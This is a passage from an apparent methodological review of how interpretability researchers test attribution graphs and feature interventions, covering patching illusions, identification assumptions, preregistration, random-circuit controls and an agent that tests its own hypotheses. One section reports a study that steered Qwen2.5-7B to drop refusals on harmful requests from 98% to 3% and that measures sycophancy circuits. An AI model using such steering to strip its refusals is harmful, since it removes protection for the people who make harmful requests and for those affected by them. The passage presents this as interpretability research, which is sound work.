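The agreement features pass all three tests. Almost all of the released test examples repeated material that Marks and colleagues had used to find the features, so Che and Li wrote new examples with 58 groups of unused nouns. Setting the features to their natural values moved the preference almost all the way from the plural verb form to the singular. Random feature sets of the same size, which fire about as often, had less than a tenth of the effect.

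Even this success depended on how the researchers wrote the values into the model. They got the scores above by adding the features' decoder vectors in the required amounts. When Che and Li tried a different edit that made the encoder's output match the requested values almost exactly, installation fell to 0.80 and rescue to 0.56. Later layers take their input from the residual stream, not the encoder, so an edit that matches the requested feature values more closely can still give those layers a less accurate input.

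For the two entity features, all four intervals include zero, but they are wide because there were only 148 pairs. The interval for installing the unknown-entity feature runs from −0.10 to 0.34, so the data are compatible with the feature contributing up to about a third of the contrast, but not with it being the main cause.

The dense directions show why one test isn't enough. In the Llama experiment, which used 400 pairs, the model abstained on 120 questions about known entities and 299 about unknown ones, a difference of 179. Installing the unknown value on the known-entity questions raised abstentions from 120 to 280, or 0.89 of the difference. Removing it from the unknown-entity questions lowered abstentions only from 299 to 287, or 0.07 of the difference. The damaging edit lowered them from 299 to 249, and restoring the direction recovered 13 of the 50 lost abstentions, or 0.26.

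Two simple arrangements would produce such mismatches. Suppose that two components carry the relevant information, and that the model abstains either when at least one is active or only when both are:

| Test on one component | Either is enough | Both are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Install it | Full effect | No effect |
| Remove it | No effect | Full effect |
| Restore it after losing both | Full effect | No effect |

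The Gemma direction looks like a necessary component that isn't sufficient on its own. The Llama direction looks like one of several that are each sufficient, except that its rescue score is lower than this would predict. A researcher who ran only the installation test would have concluded that Llama's direction explains abstention and Gemma's does not, while the removal test alone would have suggested the opposite.

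### What carries over to attribution graphs

None of these features came from an attribution graph, so the results don't show how often features in such graphs would fail. Ferrando and colleagues chose single features because they separate known from unknown entities. Researchers building a supernode choose features for their influence on the output and edit them as a group, often across several layers. A supernode is more like the agreement set in both respects, which is some reason to expect better scores. But subject-verb agreement is a simple task, and Pythia (70M) is tiny compared with the models in the case studies.

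The distinction between control and the stronger claims still applies. The California swap in the Dallas case pushed features beyond their natural values, so it is strong evidence of control but not of sufficiency. To measure sufficiency, Lindsey and colleagues would have to give the "Texas" and "California" features exactly the values they have on the Oakland prompt, then check how much of the difference between the two prompts' answers this reproduces. In the antonym study, the swap starts to work only at about four times normal strength, which suggests that the synonym features at their natural values would reproduce much less than the full difference.

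A low score would not refute the graph, because the features may carry only part of the signal, as the developers of circuit tracing believe. If so, setting them to their natural values should reproduce only part of the behaviour, and adding the missing features to the group should raise the score. But if strong steering works through an unusual pathway, there may be no missing features to find.

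### Edits that create their own effect

Swapping natural values does not rule out unusual pathways either. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that a swap along a single direction can have an effect that neither input produces by itself.

For example, suppose a model component's activation consists of two numbers. The first differs between prompts A and B but has no effect on later parts of the model. The second can change the output but is the same for both prompts. Makelov and colleagues call the first direction disconnected and the second dormant. Let the activation be (1, 0) on A and (−1, 0) on B, and let the output equal the second number. The output is then 0 on both prompts, and copying the whole activation from A to B leaves it at 0.

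Now copy only the part along the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2. The projections of A and B onto v are 1/√2 and −1/√2, so the patched activation is

(−1, 0) + (1/√2 + 1/√2) · (1, 1)/√2 = (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The output jumps to 1. The direction's disconnected half differs between the prompts and its dormant half can affect the output, so the direction appears to carry the concept although neither half does. Makelov and colleagues found a direction of this kind in an MLP layer of a language model that earlier work had judged to contribute almost nothing to the task. They do not conclude that patching is inherently unsuitable, and they also present a case in which it finds a genuine representation.

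Their construction needs directions that don't affect later layers, and the hidden neurons of an MLP have many of these. They think edits to the residual stream are less prone to the illusion. Transcoder features write to the MLP's output, which goes directly into the residual stream, so the illusion is less of a threat to circuit tracing.

Whether the effect really comes from a dormant pathway is in dispute. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, offer a more general account. Let Δh be the difference between two inputs' states at some place in the model, and let w be the gradient of the output there. If a researcher splits the difference into perpendicular parts, then, for small changes, the effects of the parts add up to the effect of the whole:

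w · Δh = w · Δh₁ + w · Δh₂ + …

So one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the other parts move the output in the opposite direction. In the example above, the diagonal has an effect of 1 and the perpendicular diagonal has an effect of −1, so the whole has an effect of 0.

Methods that learn which direction to swap by rewarding a large effect often produce a larger effect than swapping the entire state. When a small Qwen model was given a film review, swapping the learned direction moved its answer about three times as far as swapping the entire last state. Tanyel and Ayvaz changed the training objective to target the effect of swapping the whole state, and most of the excess disappeared across fourteen models. They conclude that the excess comes largely from the objective and that a larger learned effect is not stronger evidence.

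Transcoder training rewards accurate, sparse reconstruction, not changes to the output. Researchers can introduce that incentive through the design of the experiment if they increase an intervention's strength until the answer changes. Swapping the whole state provides a benchmark. If a swap of "Texas" and "California" features moved Haiku's answer further than copying the entire state at the same place, the extra effect would be a product of the edit. The alias experiment used the same benchmark to show that a feature carried too little.

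Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that a steered activation almost surely matches no activation that a prompt produces naturally. Prompts are sequences of discrete tokens, so the activations they produce are only scattered points in a continuous space. A steered activation could match one of these points only if the model's weights satisfied an exact equation, which has probability zero for randomly initialised weights, even after training. A steering vector chosen to force a match at one token would almost surely fail to match at the next.

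Mishra and colleagues conclude that "controllability does not imply prompt-reachability", and that a mechanism inferred from steering may belong to states the model never enters in ordinary use. The warning is reasonable, but their theorem covers only exact matches between steered and natural states. Averaging the activations of two ordinary prompts, or making most edits that keep a feature within its natural range, would probably also give a state that no prompt produces. For interpretation, the edited state needs to be close enough to natural ones for the model to process it in the usual way. They leave closeness to future work. In their tests on three models with about a billion parameters or fewer, the steered states were clearly separate from natural ones, though the nearest natural state usually belonged to the original prompt.

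### Compensation and recovery

Unusual pathways can make a feature look more important than it is, and compensation by other components can make it look less important. In 2023, Thomas McGrath and colleagues reported that when a researcher ablates one component of a language model, some later components that are normally dormant take over. Ablating a component may therefore have little effect even if the model was relying on it. Che and Li suggest that this could be one reason for the low removal score in Llama and the weak rescues in both models.

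If later layers partly make up for the loss of "Texas", setting the "Texas" features to zero will understate their role. Steering them to negative values may overcome this compensation, which is another possible reason to do it. Compensation also makes a weak ablation effect poor evidence against an edge in a graph, unless the researcher has checked whether other components became more active.

An ablation that suppresses a behaviour may block only one of several routes to it. Cui, Shen and Yang (2026), in *SAE Interventions are Unreliable*, found that suppressed behaviour could return while the suppressed features stayed near their fixed values. This happened in all 37 cases of a test on choosing the right name and in an average of 74.9% of cases in a test with probes. The paper concludes that a feature can be useful for controlling a behaviour without being necessary for it. In a third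 test, on refusals, the returning behaviour relied mainly on the part of the activity that the dictionary leaves unexplained. An attribution graph puts that part into its error nodes, so the model may have a path around a feature even when the graph shows no readable one.

These recoveries show that a model can produce the behaviour without the features. They count against claims that the features are necessary, but do not show whether the model uses them on ordinary inputs.

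### Validation and identification

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that all such problems have a common source, and sum up their argument as "Validation is not identification". In their view, interpretability researchers treat a successful intervention as proof of a causal mechanism without stating what else would have to be true for this to follow.

Identification is a term from causal inference. Economists studying a job training scheme cannot observe what participants would have earned without it, so they might assume that participants and non-participants with similar backgrounds would have earned the same without the scheme. Under that assumption, the data identify the scheme's effect, and readers can dispute the assumption because the economists have stated it.

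Lin and Liu list comparable assumptions for interpretability. A researcher who swaps activations between prompts assumes that:

- the components under study cover all the causal pathways (circuit completeness),
- the swap does not activate a dormant or parallel pathway (pathway exclusivity),
- the chosen measure of behaviour reflects the property of interest (metric sufficiency).

If steering a feature changes the model's behaviour, the feature is causally relevant. But this tests none of the other assumptions a researcher makes in using a dictionary of features: that the features are the units the model uses, that they don't break down into smaller ones, that each stands for a single concept, and that no important ones are missing.

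Lin and Liu examined ten papers on circuits, dictionaries and related methods, and none had a section on identification assumptions. Five treated a validation measure as causal support without separating it from such assumptions, and three more did so in part. The other two clearly separated them, and both were critiques of existing methods, one by Makelov and colleagues. The ten include an early paper on circuits made from transcoder features, but not Anthropic's two papers of March 2025.

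In a larger audit of 30 papers, two people coded each paper separately. They again found no section on assumptions, and they found the substitution in 19 to 26 papers, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the coders' disagreements. But the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they could not have seen a section in the main text. The result of 0 out of 30 was therefore almost certain in advance and adds little. The coders also often disagreed about whether a paper disclosed its assumptions, with a kappa of 0.26, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The audits are fair evidence that the practice occurs in prominent work, but Lin and Liu chose the ten papers themselves and say that neither audit measures how common the problem is in the field.

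Interpretability researchers can reply that they are much better placed than economists, because they can run the same model on the same prompt with and without an edit and don't have to assume what would have happened otherwise. Some of the assumptions on the list are also stronger than the usual claims require. For example, a group of features can represent Texas even if the individual features are divisible or don't appear in another dictionary. Researchers can also disclose limits without a numbered section, as Lindsey and colleagues do when they explain which of their effects are trivial and warn that an indirect path in a graph may not exist in the original model.

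This reply works for claims about control but not for claims about use. Researchers can say that a particular edit made Haiku answer "Sacramento" without an identification assumption. However, the unedited run shows only what Haiku answers, not which pathway produces the answer, and the edited run may have used a different one. To infer the normal pathway from the edit, researchers need to assume at least pathway exclusivity, which the patching illusion shows can fail.

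Lin and Liu also respond to the objection that formal requirements are premature, saying that they ask researchers only to state what their own experiments already assume. They accept that lists of assumptions could become boilerplate, so they want reviewers to look for assumptions that come with a test or with an account of what would change if they were false. For circuit tracing, the most useful assumption to test would be pathway exclusivity. Researchers could repeat the published swaps at natural strength, with the whole-state swap as a benchmark, and report how much of the effect remains.

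## How to keep exploration and confirmation apart

To test an attribution graph by intervention, a researcher has to choose a layer, a strength, a set of prompts and a measure of success. If they make these choices after seeing the results, the test is partly exploratory, even if the hypothesis came first. Researchers who use circuit tracing have fixed some of these choices in advance and left others open.

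### What current practice leaves open

Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and supernodes before measuring any effects, and tried to do the same with their choice of cases. These precautions don't cover the intervention settings.

Ameisen and colleagues typically tried several intervention layers and reported the one with the largest effect. In the acronym example, they chose the layer range that most suppressed the answer "DAG" separately for each supernode. They had some reason to vary the range, because different features write to different layers and a single range might cut off the effects of some features. But a fixed range is possible, since they used the same three-layer rule for every feature when they checked feature-to-feature effects on 20 prompts.

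They also increased the strength of one intervention. Setting the "say _A" supernode to −1 times its normal activation had only a minor effect on the answer, but a clearer effect appeared at −5 times. They attribute the weak result at −1 to the supernode having only one feature, whereas "say D_" has six, and to its acting on the answer only through a later group. This is plausible, but a researcher could explain a missing effect in much the same way even if the supernode played no part in the answer.

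Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) searched a much wider range of coefficients in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*. They trained small models on five languages and studied why the models often fail outside English. For example, when asked for the opposite of "men", a model may repeat "men". The graphs suggested that a copying circuit was competing with a reasoning circuit that leads to "women". To test this, they boosted the reasoning circuit with coefficients from 1 to 30, suppressed the copying circuit with coefficients from −30 to −1, and looked for the best values. They report that this consistently corrected the failures.

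That search would cover 900 combinations for each example in whole-number steps. Features related to "women" would probably produce the word at some strength, even if the model doesn't normally use them to compete with copying. The corrections are therefore good evidence that the researchers can control the answer, but weak evidence that competition between the two circuits causes the failures.

Testing a wrong hypothesis at many settings can make it more likely to appear to succeed at least once. Suppose the chance is 5% at any one setting, meaning a combination of layer and strength. With 20 independent settings, the chance of at least one apparent success is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Neighbouring layers and strengths usually give similar results, which reduces the problem. If the 20 settings behave like five independent ones, the chance is 23%. If they all succeed or fail together, it stays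 at 5%.

The 5% can be thought of as the share of irrelevant feature groups that would also produce the predicted effect. It doesn't come from measurement noise, because the same edit to the same prompt gives essentially the same next-token probabilities every time. A sweep can mislead even when the hypothesis is right, because the best of many settings overstates the typical size of the effect.

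A simulation from a neighbouring field illustrates how much such choices can matter. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) used language models as experimental subjects and tested them for anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to drift towards a number seen beforehand. Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of the experiment, varying the model family, the system prompt, the treatment of outliers and three other choices. The results ranged from strong anchoring to strong anchoring in reverse. A researcher could even select results that showed a consistent effect across three model families. Vaccaro attributes this to the experiments being easy to rerun and offering many defensible options, which is also true of interventions on features.

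### Remedies and their limits

Several precautions can reduce this freedom, but each of them deals with only some of the possible errors:

| Precaution | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Written predictions with sign and size | Counting any change as a success | Predictions that the method guarantees |
| Settings fixed on development prompts | Picking the best layer or strength for each test | Settings that work through an unusual pathway |
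| Separate test prompts | Claims that fit only the prompts that suggested them | Faults in the dictionary |
| Matched random features or graphs | Mistaking general disruption for a specific effect | Mistaking a related group of features for the right one |
| Blind labelling and scoring | Labels and scores that drift towards the hypothesis | Labels that are wrong for other reasons |
| A stated result that counts as failure | Redescribing a failure as a partial success | A bar so low that nothing fails |
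| Reporting every case tried | Mistaking rare successes for typical ones | Bias in which cases researchers try |

Predicting the size of an effect makes a test much harder to pass by accident. In the invented chain of features A, B and C, the graph implies that ablating A lowers the logit by 1.5. If the model mostly compensates for the loss, the logit falls by only 0.3, but this would still count as a success if the researcher had predicted only the direction. Predicting a minimum size is more realistic than predicting an exact one. Exact predictions would probably fail too often to be useful, because the replacement model gets the size of effects badly wrong after several layers.

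Random features are especially useful when a sweep is unavoidable, because they can go through the same sweep. A researcher could draw 99 random groups with the same number of features as the real group, from the same layers and with similar activations, then record the best result for each. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of random groups that do at least as well) / (1 + number of random groups)

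If none of 99 random groups matches the real one, p is 1/100. This test doesn't require an estimate of how correlated the settings are, because the random groups' results have similar correlations. Birardi and Paulo did something similar when they gave random features a comparable search over steering strengths. The number of random groups limits how small p can be. With three groups, it can't go below 1/4, however large the difference.

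Random features are a weak baseline, because most features active on a prompt have little to do with the answer. A larger effect from the "Texas" group would show that it matters more than an arbitrary group, but it might still represent the American South in general rather than the state.

Blinding would help at two points. One person could label the features from example texts without seeing the graph, and another could score the outputs without knowing which ones came from a steered model. A blind scorer needs a written rule, so researchers have to decide in advance whether a line ending in "hare" counts as a success for "rabbit".

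It would also help to know how often hypotheses from readable graphs fail when tested with interventions, since this would show how far to trust an untested graph.

Preregistration lets outsiders check that researchers made these choices in advance. According to Vaccaro, preregistered studies in other fields tend to report smaller effects and more null results, which is what one would expect if the practice reduces selective reporting. (Researchers may also preregister different kinds of questions.)

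A registration date is weaker evidence that a hypothesis came before its test for language models than for clinical trials. Trial data don't exist until patients enrol, but anyone with access to a model can run the test in private before registering it. Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux (2023), in *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research*, give an example in which Hippocrates examines wounded soldiers to test two hypotheses, then registers only the one he found support for. Circuit researchers could make this harder by having another team write the test prompts, or by selecting them with a random seed drawn after registration.

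Vaccaro's preregistration template also has researchers report how many prompts and models they tried beforehand and whether early results shaped their hypotheses. For circuit tracing, they should also list the layers and intervention strengths they tried. A preregistered plan can still commit researchers to a poor measure, as Jacopin's did for rhyme planning. Jacopin reported both the registered and corrected results, which let readers see the problem.

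### Separate questions and random circuits

A study of refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) uses several of these precautions together. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, started from directions in the activations of Qwen2.5-7B that control the two traits. They then looked for the connections that carry the effect of steering along these directions. Their circuits connect whole attention and MLP outputs instead of dictionary features, but the design would work for attribution graphs too. For each trait, they divided 748 questions by purpose before running any circuit experiment:

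| Purpose | Questions |
|---|---|
| Estimating the direction | 256 |
| Choosing where and how strongly to intervene | 64 |
| Scoring the connections | 64 |
| Choosing the size of the circuit | 64 |
| Final evaluation | 300, of which 64 also served to test the circuits |

On the final questions about harmful requests, steering lowered the refusal rate from 98% to 3%. The candidate circuit contained 8,000 of about 194,000 connections. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu let the steering act only through these connections, then only through the rest, and did the same with a random circuit of equal size:

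| Where the steering can act | Refusals, chosen circuit | Refusals, random circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Only inside the circuit | 9% | 98% |
| Only outside the circuit | 98% | 8% |

The chosen circuit carries almost the whole effect, and the random one carries none. This comparison used only one random circuit, but the difference is so large that it is unlikely to be due to chance.

In a test on sycophancy, ablating a circuit of 50 chosen connections lowered the average sycophancy score from 80 to 46 out of 100, but ablating 50 random connections also lowered it, to 72. About 8 points of the 34-point drop may therefore reflect general disruption. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu acknowledge that a larger sycophancy circuit has no behavioural control of equal size, so the same correction isn't possible for it.

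Using separate questions protects against overfitting, but the results can still be misinterpreted. A circuit that carries the effect of steering may not be the one that produces refusals without steering, as the study stresses. The final questions also resemble the earlier ones, so the results may not extend to other kinds of request.

Formal tests of circuits go back at least to 2024. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, derived three strict tests from what an ideal circuit should do:

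- **Equivalence:** on a random example, the circuit alone is about as likely to outperform the full model as the reverse.
- **Independence:** once the circuit is gone, the performance of the rest of the model is statistically unrelated to that of the full model.
- **Minimality:** removing any connection from the circuit matters more than removing a random connection that researchers have added to it.

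Shi and colleagues applied these tests to six known circuits. The two that programmers had built into a model by hand passed all three tests. Of the four that researchers had discovered in trained models, the circuit for repeating earlier text passed the tests for independence and minimality, and one for completing code documentation passed only the one for minimality. The other two, including the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to continue with a later year, failed all three. The team still concludes that the discovered circuits are far from random parts of the model. A real circuit can fail a strict test because it is incomplete or contains superfluous parts.

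Under these strict tests, a circuit counts as ideal unless the data show otherwise, so a small sample makes them easier to pass. Correcting for multiple tests also makes the minimality test easier to pass. Researchers who check 50 connections lower the significance level for each from 5% to 0.1%. This makes a superfluous connection harder to detect, although such corrections usually guard against exaggerated claims. Shi and colleagues also designed more flexible tests, in which a circuit has to outperform a chosen share of random circuits. These are better suited to confirming a hypothesis, because a circuit passes only if the data support it.

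### Agents that test and revise their own hypotheses

AI agents can now carry out both stages. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, built an agent called HyVE that explains the components of a circuit someone else has already located. For each component, HyVE observes its activity and proposes a role. It then writes a test plan, including which result would support the hypothesis and which would refute it, runs the test and decides whether the hypothesis holds. If the hypothesis fails, HyVE uses the failure to propose another. After three failures, it keeps the last hypothesis as a tentative explanation.

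Khan and colleagues tested HyVE on 84 small transformers whose internal structure they knew, with 163 components in total. They compared four language models as the basis for the agent:

| Language model | Correct role | Correct task description | Soundness of test plans (0–2) | Code runs without error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 63% | 1.71 | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 75% | 1.24 | 93% |
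| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 83% | 1.41 | 80% |
| Qwen-3-Coder (30B) | 67% | 25% | 0.71 | 62% |

The three proprietary models nearly always proposed hypotheses that fitted their observations. More of the failures came from incomplete test plans and broken code. Newer models will probably write better code, but better code doesn't fix an incomplete test plan.

One agent was studying a component that recognises individual words from a list of spam keywords. The agent guessed that the component combines information from earlier words to detect spam patterns that depend on position. To test this, it planned to alter the component's activity on spam words and expected the model to perform worse. But the model would also perform worse if the component only recognised individual words, so the test could not show that the guess was wrong.

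On these simple circuits, the agents often found the right explanation without testing it. Removing the testing stage lowered the share of correct task descriptions by 14 percentage points for Gemini, 10 for Claude, 3 for GPT-5.4 and 1 for Qwen. Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general coding agent, without prescribing a workflow. It described 77% of the tasks correctly, the same share as HyVE with the same language model. It intervened on the circuit in only 15 tasks, relied on observation alone in 12, and inferred the answer from example inputs and outputs without loading the model in the other 4.

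Guessing works less well on harder circuits. When Khan and colleagues applied HyVE to ten components of an addition circuit in Llama-3-8B, human raters judged 8 of Claude's descriptions correct, 6 of GPT-5.4's and 1 of Gemini's. Gemini had written the most accurate task descriptions on the small transformers, but here it often mistook signals that merely correlate with the answer for its causes.

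An agent that revises its hypotheses in a loop can still run confirmatory tests. HyVE states what would refute a hypothesis before running the test. A revised hypothesis can also get a fair test if the agent hasn't seen the relevant results. The test becomes exploratory again if the agent reuses results that shaped the new hypothesis, or changes the test until the hypothesis passes.

Repeated attempts also raise the chance of a false success. Suppose the agent never thinks of the correct role, and each wrong hypothesis has a 20% chance of passing. The chance that at least one of three passes is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. HyVE moves on to the next component as soon as a hypothesis passes. If that hypothesis had to pass one more test on new inputs, with no further revision, the chance of accepting a wrong one would fall to about 0.49 × 0.2, or 10%. This assumes that the final test's errors are independent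 of the earlier ones. A plan like the one for the spam detector would probably pass a second time, so it would be better for a different agent or a person to design the final test.

### How much a young field should fix in advance

Some researchers think strict rules like these don't suit the current state of interpretability. Lindsey and colleagues describe the field as "pre-paradigmatic" and still looking for the right abstractions, and they point out that descriptive science was essential to many breakthroughs in biology. They offer their case studies as existence proofs. They think qualitative investigations are ultimately the best way to judge a method, just as a microscope's discoveries are the best measure of its value.

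The discovery of rhyme planning supports their position, because a plan written beforehand would probably have focused on the improvisation they expected.

Søgaard and colleagues present the wider dispute as a dialogue between two invented philosophers, Socart, who doubts preregistration, and Zeny, who defends it. Socart cites a study showing that a multilingual model transfers knowledge between languages with different scripts, and does so best between languages of similar structure. He argues that the researchers could hardly have known in advance which comparisons would be interesting. Zeny replies that exploratory work like this wouldn't need registration. Socart worries that registration would become a badge of honour, so supervisors would steer students away from exploration, which Zeny would welcome.

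Socart also argues that freedom to change a hypothesis can keep researchers from doing something worse, which is searching for data that support the original one. In the example, Ann and Bob expect the same training technique to win a comparison, but find that another does better. Ann publishes this result as if she had predicted it, while Bob keeps trying datasets until he finds some on which his favourite wins. Ann's paper at least reports something true about the techniques. Søgaard and colleagues conclude that researchers should be able to reclassify a planned study as exploratory, so that Ann could publish her result without claiming to have predicted it.

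Labels of this kind take very little effort to add. For example, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) asks readers to treat its results like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting rather than a mature paper.

Vaccaro argues for adopting stricter rules early, because the social sciences did so only after a crisis. In a large replication project in 2015, 97% of the original studies had reported statistically significant results, but only 36% of the replications did. Interventions on a model are much less noisy than experiments on people, so replications on the same prompt with the same settings seem unlikely to fail that often. High failure rates seem more plausible on new prompts and new models, as the mixed results on rhyme planning suggest.

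The existence-proof argument is sound, so researchers who claim only that "Texas" features help to produce "Austin" on one prompt don't have to test other prompts. But they still need controls and a fair account of the settings they tried, because the best result of a long sweep can make a causal claim about even one prompt look true when it isn't. If they claim that a model generally plans its rhymes or generally finds the state first, they also need to test new prompts.

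Confirmation needn't restrict exploration, since it can begin after exploration ends. Once a dictionary exists, a few thousand confirmation runs on short prompts also take far less compute than training a transcoder. The main drawback is the risk of a clear negative result.

### A protocol for the Dallas example

The following protocol would test whether a model generally uses features that represent the state to answer questions like the one about Dallas. Researchers could run it on Gemma-2 (2B), since the model and suitable dictionaries are public. The numbers are illustrative.

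1. **Explore ten states.** Include Texas and California. Compute graphs, group features and sweep layers and strengths freely, but keep a record of everything tried.
2. **Fix the procedure.** Write down one rule for finding a state's features, one intervention layer, and one strength each for suppressing and injecting them. The layer should be early enough for later MLPs to respond, so that the result isn't guaranteed.
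3. **Prepare the other 40 states.** For each, choose two cities that are not the capital and whose names don't also belong to a well-known city in another state, which rules out Portland. Use the first city to find the state's features and the second to test them. Whoever labels the features sees only their example texts. Before any intervention, drop the states for which the unedited model gets either question wrong.
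4. **Predict the effects.** Suppressing the state's features will at least halve the probability of the correct capital in at least 75% of the states. Replacing them with another state's features will make that other state's capital the most likely answer in at least half.
5. **Define failure.** If either figure falls short, that prediction has failed, even if the average effect is large.
6. **Add controls.** Draw 99 random groups for each state, matched by number, layer, token position and activation, and treat them in exactly the same way. The real features must succeed in more states than any of the 99 random sets.
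7. **Register the plan and run it once.** Draw a random seed after registration to decide which states to swap. Report the result for every state, including those dropped in step 3.

The 75% threshold would be hard to reach by luck. If all 40 states remain, at least 30 have to succeed. A wrong hypothesis with a 50% chance of success in each state would reach this number about 0.1% of the time, while a correct one with an 85% chance would reach it about 97% of the time. These figures assume that the states are independent. The model probably handles many of them in the same way, so both kinds of error are more likely than calculated here.

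If both predictions hold, state features contribute to the answer for most states, although the model may also have a shortcut from city to capital. Tests at natural strength and with another dictionary would still be worthwhile, for the reasons given earlier.

Suppose instead that suppression works but the swaps fail, mostly for less populous states. The researchers might suspect that the dictionary has too few features for those states. This hypothesis is reasonable, but it comes from the results on the 40 test states, so those results can't also confirm it. The researchers would have to write it down and test it on new cases, such as cities in Canadian provinces.
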